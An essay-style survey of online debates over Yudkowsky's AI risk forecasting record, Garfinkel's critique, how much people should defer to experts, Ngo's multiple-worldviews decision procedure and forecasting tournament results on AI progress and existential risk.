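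Garfinkel found Yudkowsky's reasons too weak for such an extreme forecast. One was that the human genome fits into less than a gigabyte, so the design of a mind can't be very long. Another was that a small change in brain architecture seems to separate humans from chimpanzees, who do no science. Garfinkel replied that a human-level mind might well need only a short program but still take enormous computing power to train. By 2022, computing power and data had clearly been central to a decade of progress.

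Garfinkel may have made Yudkowsky's forecast sound more extreme than it was. He writes in his main text that Yudkowsky suggested economic output could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week. But in the passage Garfinkel quotes in a footnote, Yudkowsky says that this "doesn't sound right" except at the very end, once the AI has nanotechnology, and that some years of slower improvement would come first. Garfinkel thought ten orders of magnitude with a delay would be extreme enough.

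Habryka still expected sudden progress, and he cited Paul Christiano as having said that Hanson's predictions looked particularly bad. Christiano corrected him in the thread, explaining that he had said this only about Hanson's timelines. He thought the world looked more like Hanson's predictions on whether progress would be gradual and whether it would be spread across many groups. Habryka then amended his comment.

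The writer Gwern, who had followed Yudkowsky's work since about 2003, was amazed that anyone could think the past decade had vindicated Hanson. Hanson had expected many separate systems, each built by specialists for its own problem. Instead, simple general designs that fit into a few dozen lines of code were taking over one field after another. Garfinkel granted that Hanson hadn't done well either. For example, Hanson had praised CYC, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand, which now looks like a dead end. Bensinger thought Yudkowsky had done better than Hanson overall, but agreed that Yudkowsky had underestimated how much computing power AGI would need and had failed to foresee the success of deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data.

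### Arguments he may have trusted too much

The next two examples concern how strongly Yudkowsky held his views, regardless of whether he was right. Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s. Garfinkel thinks the arguments of the time had gaps too large to justify that estimate. In particular, they assumed an extremely sudden take-off, which many researchers later came to doubt.

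Habryka thought the arguments were sound and put his own chance of doom above 50%. He couldn't remember anyone saying that the arguments required a fast take-off. Garfinkel pointed out that Yudkowsky had listed rapid gains in capability among his premises in a 2016 exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, and that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* spends two chapters on the subject. Habryka then agreed that the arguments assumed a take-off lasting between a week and ten years. He thought humanity would probably be doomed whether it took a week or a year, but said things would look very different if AI spent five years or more at around the human level. They were partly arguing about what counts as fast. A take-off that lasts several years gives people more time to notice problems and respond, so Garfinkel's point is strongest against arguments that assume days or weeks.

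The fifth example is coherence arguments. Their premise is that an agent with inconsistent preferences can be led into sure losses, for instance by paying to swap A for B, B for C and C for A. Their conclusion is that a capable AI will act as if it were maximising a single consistent measure of value. Yudkowsky presented such an argument at the start of an introductory talk on AI risk in 2016. Garfinkel thinks later critics showed that we can infer little or nothing from it about how future AI will behave.

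One of those critics, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, thought Garfinkel had overlooked a more charitable reading of Yudkowsky's 2016 talk. Shah rejects the argument that an AI will pursue dangerous goals merely because it is intelligent and therefore coherent. He has more sympathy for the argument that people build AI to get things done, that such systems will probably have separate beliefs and goals, and that bad goals would then be dangerous. He thought the talk would lead most listeners to the first argument, but that Yudkowsky might have meant the second and compressed it too much. If so, Yudkowsky explained himself badly, which is a lesser fault than trusting a bad argument.

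Commenters also proposed as an example Yudkowsky's 2008 claim that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is obviously true. In this interpretation, every possible outcome of a measurement happens, each in its own branch of reality. Christiano broadly agreed with Yudkowsky's essays on the subject and thought they had held up well. But he thought Yudkowsky was wrong to compare many worlds to the fact that the Earth goes round the Sun, which we could be sure of even if our physics turned out to be badly mistaken. This example fits the charge of overconfidence better than a charge of poor judgement.

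### Whether he owned up to the misses

Garfinkel's last example is that Yudkowsky didn't seem to have taken these failures into account. Habryka replied that Yudkowsky had disowned his early views dozens of times. In a later dialogue, Yudkowsky mocks his younger self as "a certain teenaged futurist" who in 1999 predicted superhuman AI for 2020 and a nanotechnological war before 2015. He still believes the arguments in the disputed examples, so he would have little reason to apologise for them. Bensinger added that Yudkowsky had written about 20,000 words on his youthful mistakes, under titles such as "The Magnitude of His Own Folly".

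Garfinkel knew of the essays, but as he remembered them, they mostly explain why Yudkowsky took so long to see that AI could be dangerous. He had looked for a passage in which Yudkowsky says what he learned about forecasting from expecting nanotechnology to kill everyone, and hadn't found one. The dialogue that Habryka quoted comes close. In it, Yudkowsky says that hardly anyone was putting probabilities on forecasts in 1999, and that he noticed his mistake because he had been willing to be plainly wrong. Habryka read this as Yudkowsky admitting that he had reasoned badly and wouldn't do so again. But it doesn't answer Garfinkel's question, which was why Yudkowsky should now be trusted with another extreme forecast about a new technology.

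### Being early and being accurate

The most popular reply came from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who disagreed that Yudkowsky's mixed record means people should treat him like any other well-informed person. He wrote that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for original work, and that nobody could write a post like Garfinkel's about most other researchers because they never made big claims. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but would still defer to the general direction of his views more than to almost anyone else's. He thought deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously.

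Garfinkel replied that an unusually innovative thinker need not have unusually reliable credences. Suppose someone puts 90% on each of ten bold ideas and four turn out to be right. Their eleventh idea is certainly worth reading about, but 90% would be too much confidence to place in it. Garfinkel said the community already took AI risk seriously, so it now needed to know whether the risk was nearer to 5% or 99%.

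Ngo also saw a bias in judging people by their public statements. Yudkowsky may state his impressions, while more cautious researchers state all-things-considered beliefs. The cautious researchers' records will then look better even if their own thinking is worse, and choosing whom to follow by such records can contribute to a deference cascade. This is a good reason to ask which kind of belief a forecaster is reporting, but it helps less in deciding whether to believe Yudkowsky's figure, since readers still have to adjust an impression themselves.

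Gwern thought the list missed the most important fact, that almost nobody worried about AI when Yudkowsky started and whole organisations now work on it, largely because of him. Garfinkel accepted this as a real point in Yudkowsky's favour but not as proof that he was well calibrated. Suppose that in 2020 someone had given a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. When Russia invaded Ukraine, most people raised their own estimates towards that figure, though not to anywhere near it, and the person who gave the warning was probably still overconfident.

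Yudkowsky was also not always ahead of others on AI risk. One commenter found a December 1998 mailing-list exchange in which Yudkowsky argued for letting a superintelligent AI choose its own morality. Bostrom explained to him that an AI could be highly intelligent without having any motive to act morally, a point that later became one of the basic arguments for AI risk.

Bensinger wanted people to judge thinkers at least as much by the visible quality of their reasoning as by their past forecasts. He argued that because nobody can run simple experiments on AGI, ignoring the arguments would mean throwing away most of the evidence about whom to trust. He thought people in effective altruism deferred to Yudkowsky far too much, but only because they deferred far too much in general. He wanted them to defer much less overall, while still giving Yudkowsky a large share of the deference that remained.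 This is good advice for anyone able to assess the arguments, but Garfinkel had written mainly for people who had followed the debate a little and would rely on reputations anyway. A record of past forecasts is easier for them to use.

### What Garfinkel took back

Garfinkel posted his second thoughts in the same thread. He conceded that the central thesis was "importantly under-supported". He had named two reasons to give Yudkowsky extra weight: Yudkowsky had probably thought about AI risk longer than anyone and had developed many of the first arguments. But Garfinkel had never weighed these reasons against the examples. He thought he should have either done so or presented the post only as some evidence about how reliable Yudkowsky's estimates are. He also said he would add caveats to the example about coherence arguments, or drop it.

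Garfinkel explained how he had picked the examples and said he regretted not including this explanation originally. Some years earlier, he had read old papers and mailing lists and come to think that a dramatic, overconfident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky at each stage of his career. The examples were the first ones that came to mind. When he realised he couldn't defend the claim about every stage, he called them cherry-picked instead. One commenter pointed out that the two clear misses came from the same early stage. Another said you can't learn much from a list of someone's faults unless you know how many such a search would normally turn up. Garfinkel hadn't done the same search for anyone else.

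Garfinkel stood by his claims that Yudkowsky had a pattern of dramatic, overconfident predictions and that being first doesn't make someone reliable. Pioneers may grow attached to their theories, and some people are early only because they become confident before the evidence justifies it. Garfinkel still thought we should defer to pioneers somewhat more, other things being equal, but he didn't see Yudkowsky's influence as a further reason to defer to him. He argued that Yudkowsky's judgement would be just as good if he had never published anything and a freak magnetic storm had put the same ideas into his readers' heads. One commenter disagreed, arguing that Yudkowsky's choice to publish showed he knew which ideas mattered.

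Garfinkel also took the reaction to the April post as a sign of how much people deferred to Yudkowsky, since the post had a large effect without offering significant new arguments. Bensinger objected that Yudkowsky had published hundreds of thousands of words of argument in the preceding months. Someone else doubted that many of the people affected had read those arguments.

### The record in late 2026

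Nobody can yet tell whether Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom or Garfinkel's estimate of a few per cent is more accurate, but some of the forecasts behind them are easier to judge than they were in 2022. Garfinkel's criticism of Yudkowsky's views on computing power has held up. The leading AI systems come from large companies that train them on huge numbers of specialised chips, and no small team with a clever idea has overtaken these companies. AGI could still turn out to need far less computing power than they use.

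Events have supported Yudkowsky more on self-improvement. AI now speeds up AI research, and METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace. This speedup is an early form of the feedback he described in 2008. So far it has worked over months, inside a large company with close competitors, so it is more gradual and less local than the basement scenario. Habryka took Hanson to expect decades between human-level and vastly superhuman AI. If that reading is right, Hanson's forecast now looks too slow, although Christiano thought neither debater had been specific enough to say.

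Yudkowsky also looks better on timelines than he did when Garfinkel wrote. In 2022 a commenter called Yudkowsky's attack on Cotra's report weak and added it to the case against him. As Bensinger described it, Yudkowsky's main point was that comparisons with biology gave no strong reason to expect AGI around 2050 rather than 2030. Cotra and many others have since moved to much earlier dates. One person even defended the 2020 date Yudkowsky forecast as a teenager, pointing out that almost everyone else in 1999 would have put the chance of AGI in the 2020s at close to zero. This doesn't excuse his forecast that his own team would build AGI by about 2010.

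Yudkowsky and Christiano also made forecasts that allow a cleaner test. In late 2021, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores by solving five of the six problems. Both men had thought this unlikely, but Yudkowsky had given it at least twice the probability, so someone who had considered them equally good at such forecasts should now favour him by about 2 to 1. This is modest evidence from a single question, and it concerns how fast AI improves rather than how likely it is to kill everyone.

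## Choosing advisers and acting on their views

People mostly defer because they have a decision to make, such as how to split a foundation's budget between preventing pandemics and making AI safe, or which degree to pick. In the comments on Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah argued over whether such people should adopt a trusted person's probabilities and work out for themselves what to do, or follow that person's advice.

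### Borrowing a probability

Ngo had written that deference mainly helps people decide which ideas to take seriously. Shah agreed about researchers, who have to come up with something new, but thought people who have to act now also need to know how likely things are. One of his examples was whether funders should move nearly all their biosecurity money to AI. Preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone only helps if AI doesn't kill everyone anyway. Shah had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom from AI at 99.99%, which would cut the value of the work 10,000-fold. Shah's own estimate was below 50%, which cuts the value less than twofold. The work is therefore worth more than 5,000 times as much on Shah's estimate as on the one attributed to Yudkowsky.

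Shah also imagined an organisation devoted to treating Yudkowsky's health problems so that Yudkowsky could get more done. Shah guessed that Yudkowsky would rate it about 1,000 times as important as all other alignment work, while he himself would rate it a tenth or a hundredth as important. Ngo doubted that Yudkowsky had ever claimed so much.

Ngo objected that Shah was adopting Yudkowsky's estimates one at a time. If you adopt Yudkowsky's view of how much AI matters, you should also adopt his view of how much funding can help, which Ngo inferred was very little. Ngo then estimated the health organisation's value himself. He assumed that it depends mainly on whether a few claims behind Yudkowsky's research are right, and that Yudkowsky is 90% sure of them while Ngo and everyone else in the field are 10% sure. If you give Yudkowsky no special weight, you get a probability of about 0.1 that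 the claims are right. If you halve his 90% for overconfidence and give the result 30% of the weight, you get 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1, or about 0.2. This much deference only doubles the organisation's value, and Ngo thought a factor of two rarely decides a grant in such an uncertain field.

Shah called this "a crazy way to do cost-effectiveness analyses". Suppose two people are comparing deworming with GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people. One is 70% sure that deworming's supporters are right, and the other is 50% sure. Their estimates of deworming's value may differ by more than a factor of 1.4, because they may also disagree about how much good each charity does. Shah said Ngo's reasoning would imply that no project could be more than about ten times as valuable as one that its critics prefer.

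Both of Shah's examples change if you defer only partly. If you give Yudkowsky's view 30% of the weight and Shah's 70%, and Shah's chance of doom is 50%, then the chance of avoiding doom is 0.3 × 0.0001 + 0.7 × 0.5, or about 35%. Biosecurity work is then worth about 30% less than it is on Shah's view, and it becomes 5,000 times less valuable only if you defer to Yudkowsky completely.

For the health organisation, the weighted average of the two ratings is 0.3 × 1,000 + 0.7 × 0.1, so it looks about 300 times as important as other alignment work. But you could also rate the other work relative to the organisation. Yudkowsky would then say a thousandth and Shah would say ten, which averages to 0.3 × 0.001 + 0.7 × 10, so the other work looks about seven times as important as the organisation. The opinions and weights are the same in both sums, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one unit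 to the other.

Ngo would avoid the problem by dividing resources between advisers instead of averaging their estimates. An adviser who thinks one project is 1,000 times better than another would still control only the share of your money you set aside for them.

### Ngo's procedure

Shah summed up what Ngo seemed to want: choose a panel of people, weight them by how good they seem, and spend a matching share of your resources on what each one recommends. Ngo agreed, with some changes, and in July 2022 he published a fuller version as *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*. A worldview is a connected set of beliefs that yields answers and advice on many questions at once, such as an ideology, a scientific paradigm or one person's outlook. Ngo's method is for people who can't merge several worldviews into one, because they lack the time or don't understand them well enough. It has three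 steps:

1. Estimate how useful each worldview's advice is, judging by how well its past advice would have worked out for someone like you.
2. Work out what each worldview would have you do, and which of your decisions matter most to it.
3. Combine the advice into one plan. Each worldview gets its way on the decisions it cares about most and gives way on the others, and those with more weight get more influence.

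This is modelled on the parliament that Bostrom (2009) suggested for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain before they vote.

To show what can go wrong when you average beliefs first, Ngo describes two views about applying to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). On one view, you will probably get in but regret going. On the other, you will probably be rejected but would have loved it. Suppose the first view gives you a 90% chance of getting in and a 10% chance of being happy there, and the second reverses those numbers. On either view, you have a 9% chance of getting in and being happy. If you average each probability separately, you get 50% for both, which multiply to 25%. Averaging makes applying look almost three times as promising as it does on either view, even though neither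 view would justify putting much effort into it.

Putting each decision to a separate vote can also go wrong. Suppose three equally trusted advisers each have a sensible plan for you. Ana says to quit your job and take a full-time course, Ben says to keep your job, and Chloe says to quit and start a charity. They vote two to one for quitting, two to one against the course, and two to one against the charity. Following all three votes would leave you with no job, course or charity, which none of them recommended.

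Voting in sequence and ruling out anything that would leave you idle doesn't help much, because the order then decides the outcome. If you vote on quitting first and the course second, you get Chloe's plan. If you vote on quitting first and the charity second, you get Ana's. If you vote on quitting last, you get Ben's. Ngo wants the advisers to bargain over whole plans. If Ben mostly cares that you don't run out of money, he might accept Ana's course as long as you save a year's living costs first.

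### Objections to the procedure

Bargaining helps little when two advisers care equally about a single either-or choice. Ngo thinks this is rare outside toy examples, because real decisions usually offer many options and money can be split. An adviser who gets half the budget can usually achieve much more than half of what they wanted, since they can pay for the best things first. He admits that nobody has a formal method for finding the right compromise, and that good bargaining requires advisers to understand each other, which is work the procedure was supposed to avoid. He still thinks bargaining is practical for a handful of decisions, because people have an intuitive sense of a fair deal.

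Advice is also harder to score than forecasts. If someone advises you on a dozen fields and you enter one, you never find out how good the rest of the advice was, whereas you can check a dozen forecasts even if you act on none of them. Ngo therefore expects people to keep judging advisers mostly by their forecasts, but wants them to remember that they need good advice. For that purpose, overconfidence matters less, because an adviser who is 90% sure of something will often recommend the same thing as one who is 50% sure. Making original forecasts that are right in direction matters more. Someone who never believes extreme claims will usually be right, but may miss the few opportunities that matter most.

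Shah found the panel reasonable but thought its weights mattered a great deal. Cutting someone's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 moves a fifth of your resources. When he said that going from 10% to 20% was also a big change, Ngo answered that it would make little difference to funding for AI alignment, because in 2022 the field didn't know how to use more money. Shah pointed out that the panel would also direct people and political influence. Someone who introduces newcomers to the field would start two in ten of them on Yudkowsky's approach instead of one in ten, and more of them would end up working on it. Shah is right that the weights matter. Ngo's procedure makes an adviser's exact probabilities less important, but you still have to decide how much to trust the adviser, which was the question Garfinkel had raised.

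One LessWrong commenter thought the approach was a mistake because it relies even less on understanding why people believe what they do. The commenter argued that most worldviews include strong claims about only a few things and seldom conflict, and that when they do, you should find out where each one stops working or admit that you don't know. Ngo replied that broad worldviews conflict even on subjects they cover in little detail. For example, an environmentalist may know little about economics and a neoliberal little about the environment, but each is confident that the facts will support their view. Ngo agreed that it is better to examine the reasoning within a worldview when you can, and the commenter concluded that they might not disagree after all.

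### What makes a good adviser

Shah and Ngo also gave rough scores out of ten to three ways of choosing advisers. Shah rated how easy each one is to judge, and both rated how strongly it correlates with how much good an adviser's recommendations will do.

| What you judge | How easy it is (Shah) | Link to future good (Shah) | Link to future good (Ngo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of beliefs | 5 | 3 | 3 for the right direction, 2 for calibration |
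| Coherence of the worldview | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Results of past advice | 1 | 7 | No mark |

These guesses show where Ngo and Shah disagreed. Ngo valued coherence because he thought the biggest successes often come from people with a strong, unified view. Shah replied that nearly everyone you would consider deferring to is already coherent, and that many coherent views are wrong. Ngo thought experts become much less coherent outside their usual subjects, as when machine learning researchers talk about AGI.

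Ngo and Shah also disagreed about how hard it is to judge past advice. Ngo considered Yudkowsky an easy case, since he got people to start technical work on alignment much earlier. Shah agreed that this was probably good overall, but several machine learning researchers had told him they dismissed "that crazy stuff from Yudkowsky". He also wondered how many people would have taken up alignment without Yudkowsky, and whether his forceful style had led some of them to the wrong problems. These questions are hard to answer even about someone so well known, so Shah's low mark for ease seems fair. Shah would use all three guides together.

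### What the forecasting tournament found

Accuracy is the easiest of the three to measure, and the Forecasting Research Institute has tested it in both experts and skilled forecasters. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, some of them experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change and the rest superforecasters. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's stages. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts with people of their own type. The organisers then combined each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the merged groups debated again and submitted new forecasts.

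*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts and superforecasters didn't change each other's minds much, despite having four months and a reward for sharing their best arguments. The experts remained more pessimistic, especially about AI. The paper suggests that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, particularly on long-run questions, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. Those most worried about AI made especially extreme long-run forecasts, but not short-run ones, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. In a later project by the Forecasting Research Institute, 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together to find out why. The worried group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.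 Your estimate would therefore differ more than 160-fold depending on which group you deferred to.

By September 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and it published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress. On average, experts had given a 24.6% probability to the outcomes on three language and maths benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, and superforecasters had given 9.7%. Experts had given AI an 8.6% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025, close to Christiano's 8%, and superforecasters had given it 2.3%.

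But the experts did worse on climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither beat a simple rule that assumes nothing will change or one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts, however, was much more accurate than a typical individual's.

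The institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their views on long-run risk. If you had deferred only to the most accurate forecasters, you would have heard much the same opinions about existential risk as from the least accurate. This is weak evidence about AI in particular, because the 38 questions ranged from hydrogen prices to nuclear weapons. Still, you can't yet use someone's good short-term record to decide whether to believe the 20% or the 0.12% estimate.

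For forecasts of AI progress over a year or two, people who know the field seem to be the better choice. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises a test that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran on AI benchmarks between 2021 and 2023, in which superforecasters underestimated progress the most. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low. More recent forecasts have done better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast in a survey was close on four of five benchmarks. It was 20 percentage points too low on the fifth, a test of hacking skills, apparently in part because some respondents didn't extend the existing trend. A non-expert could therefore start with the trend and ask experts for reasons to depart from it.

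### Donations and careers

Most people in effective altruism face these questions when they donate or choose a job. In *Deference Culture in EA*, Joey Savoie (2022), who co-founded an organisation that helps people start charities, says that how much to defer depends on how much you know and how much time you will spend. In his example, a driver who has never looked under the bonnet should trust the mechanic, but a hobbyist who has spent thousands of hours on cars may know more than the mechanic about a rare engine part.

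Savoie's first example is John, who has read one book on effective altruism and has a career he likes. John gives 10% of his income to charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates charities full-time, and Savoie thinks this is the ideal choice for him. Sally has led a university group, works full-time in the movement and knows of opportunities that most people have missed. She spends several dozen hours looking into a couple of them, then decides that professional grantmakers must know better and divides her donation evenly between their funds. Savoie considers this a loss, because Sally could have been a grantmaker herself and was in a good position to find something the professionals had overlooked.

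Under Ngo's procedure, Sally could instead put some of her money into what she found and leave the rest to the funds, so that her own judgement counts where she knows most. This would also limit the damage if she were wrong.

Savoie thinks people should defer less as they learn more, especially on questions of value. GiveWell's research is a good guide to saving lives from malaria, but GiveWell is much less sure how to weigh extra income against lives saved. He thinks even a beginner should check whether GiveWell is the best evaluator by reading its critics and looking at its competitors, because asking the leader of the local group would just be deferring to someone else. Someone who has worked in the movement for years can still defer on which of two similar malaria charities is better, but should think independently about what the whole movement might be getting wrong. A wellbeing researcher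 described the opposite habit in another thread, saying that people would listen to him, say they couldn't think of any objections, and defer to GiveWell anyway.

Daniel Kokotajlo questioned whether effective altruists defer more than other people. He thought they were mainly more open about it than the graduate and law students he had known. Other people, he said, just say "I think X", perhaps without knowing why. Another forum user later wrote that environmentalists and academics defer more than effective altruists. Both were giving personal impressions. A commenter called Judith replied to Kokotajlo that the movement defers a lot by its own standards, and he agreed. He wanted most members to defer less, especially on AI timelines.

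Another commenter, oh54321, argued that effective altruists should defer less than other people, because many of their questions are about ethics or the distant future, where experts have little advantage over a bright student. The commenter also found it suspicious that so many effective altruists had reached the same answers. People can admit that they defer and still defer too much, so this openness may make a community look more reliable than it is.

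Stefan Schubert thought that many effective altruists defer too little. In his view, most people give their own beliefs far too much weight, and members of the movement have only partly corrected for this. He pointed to forum users who criticise long-standing practices without asking whether others have already thought the matter through. He admitted that whether these users defer too little depends on whether you find their criticisms convincing. Savoie answered that experienced people had advised against starting both his own organisation and FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was then one of the movement's biggest donors. FTX collapsed five months later, and a jury convicted its founder of fraud, which weakens the second example.

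Schubert's position is a form of epistemic modesty. A commenter called Emrik showed how giving each person's view equal weight can mislead. Suppose you and a colleague both start at odds of 1 to 6 that a project will work. You then see different evidence, and you move to 2 to 1 while your colleague moves to 1 to 2. Splitting the difference would lower your confidence. But your colleague's evidence tripled their odds, so it also supported the project. If the two sets of evidence are independent, you should triple your own odds to 6 to 1, or about 86%. So it helps to ask advisers what changed their minds and by how much, as well as what they now believe.

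Emrik also thought that how much to defer depends on your role. People who hand out money need accurate beliefs, so they should defer whenever others know more, while people looking for new ideas should search where others aren't looking, even if that makes them wrong more often. Shah had made much the same distinction between decision-makers and researchers, and Ngo said he had never disputed it.

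A career is harder to divide than a budget, and Ngo thought people should defer much less when choosing their work than when spending money. He was most excited about people acting on strong worldviews of their own. He had already warned in *The career and the community* (2019) that social pressure was pushing new graduates towards jobs at effective altruist organisations. He argued that most of them should spend at least their first few years building skills and other career assets wherever they could best do so.
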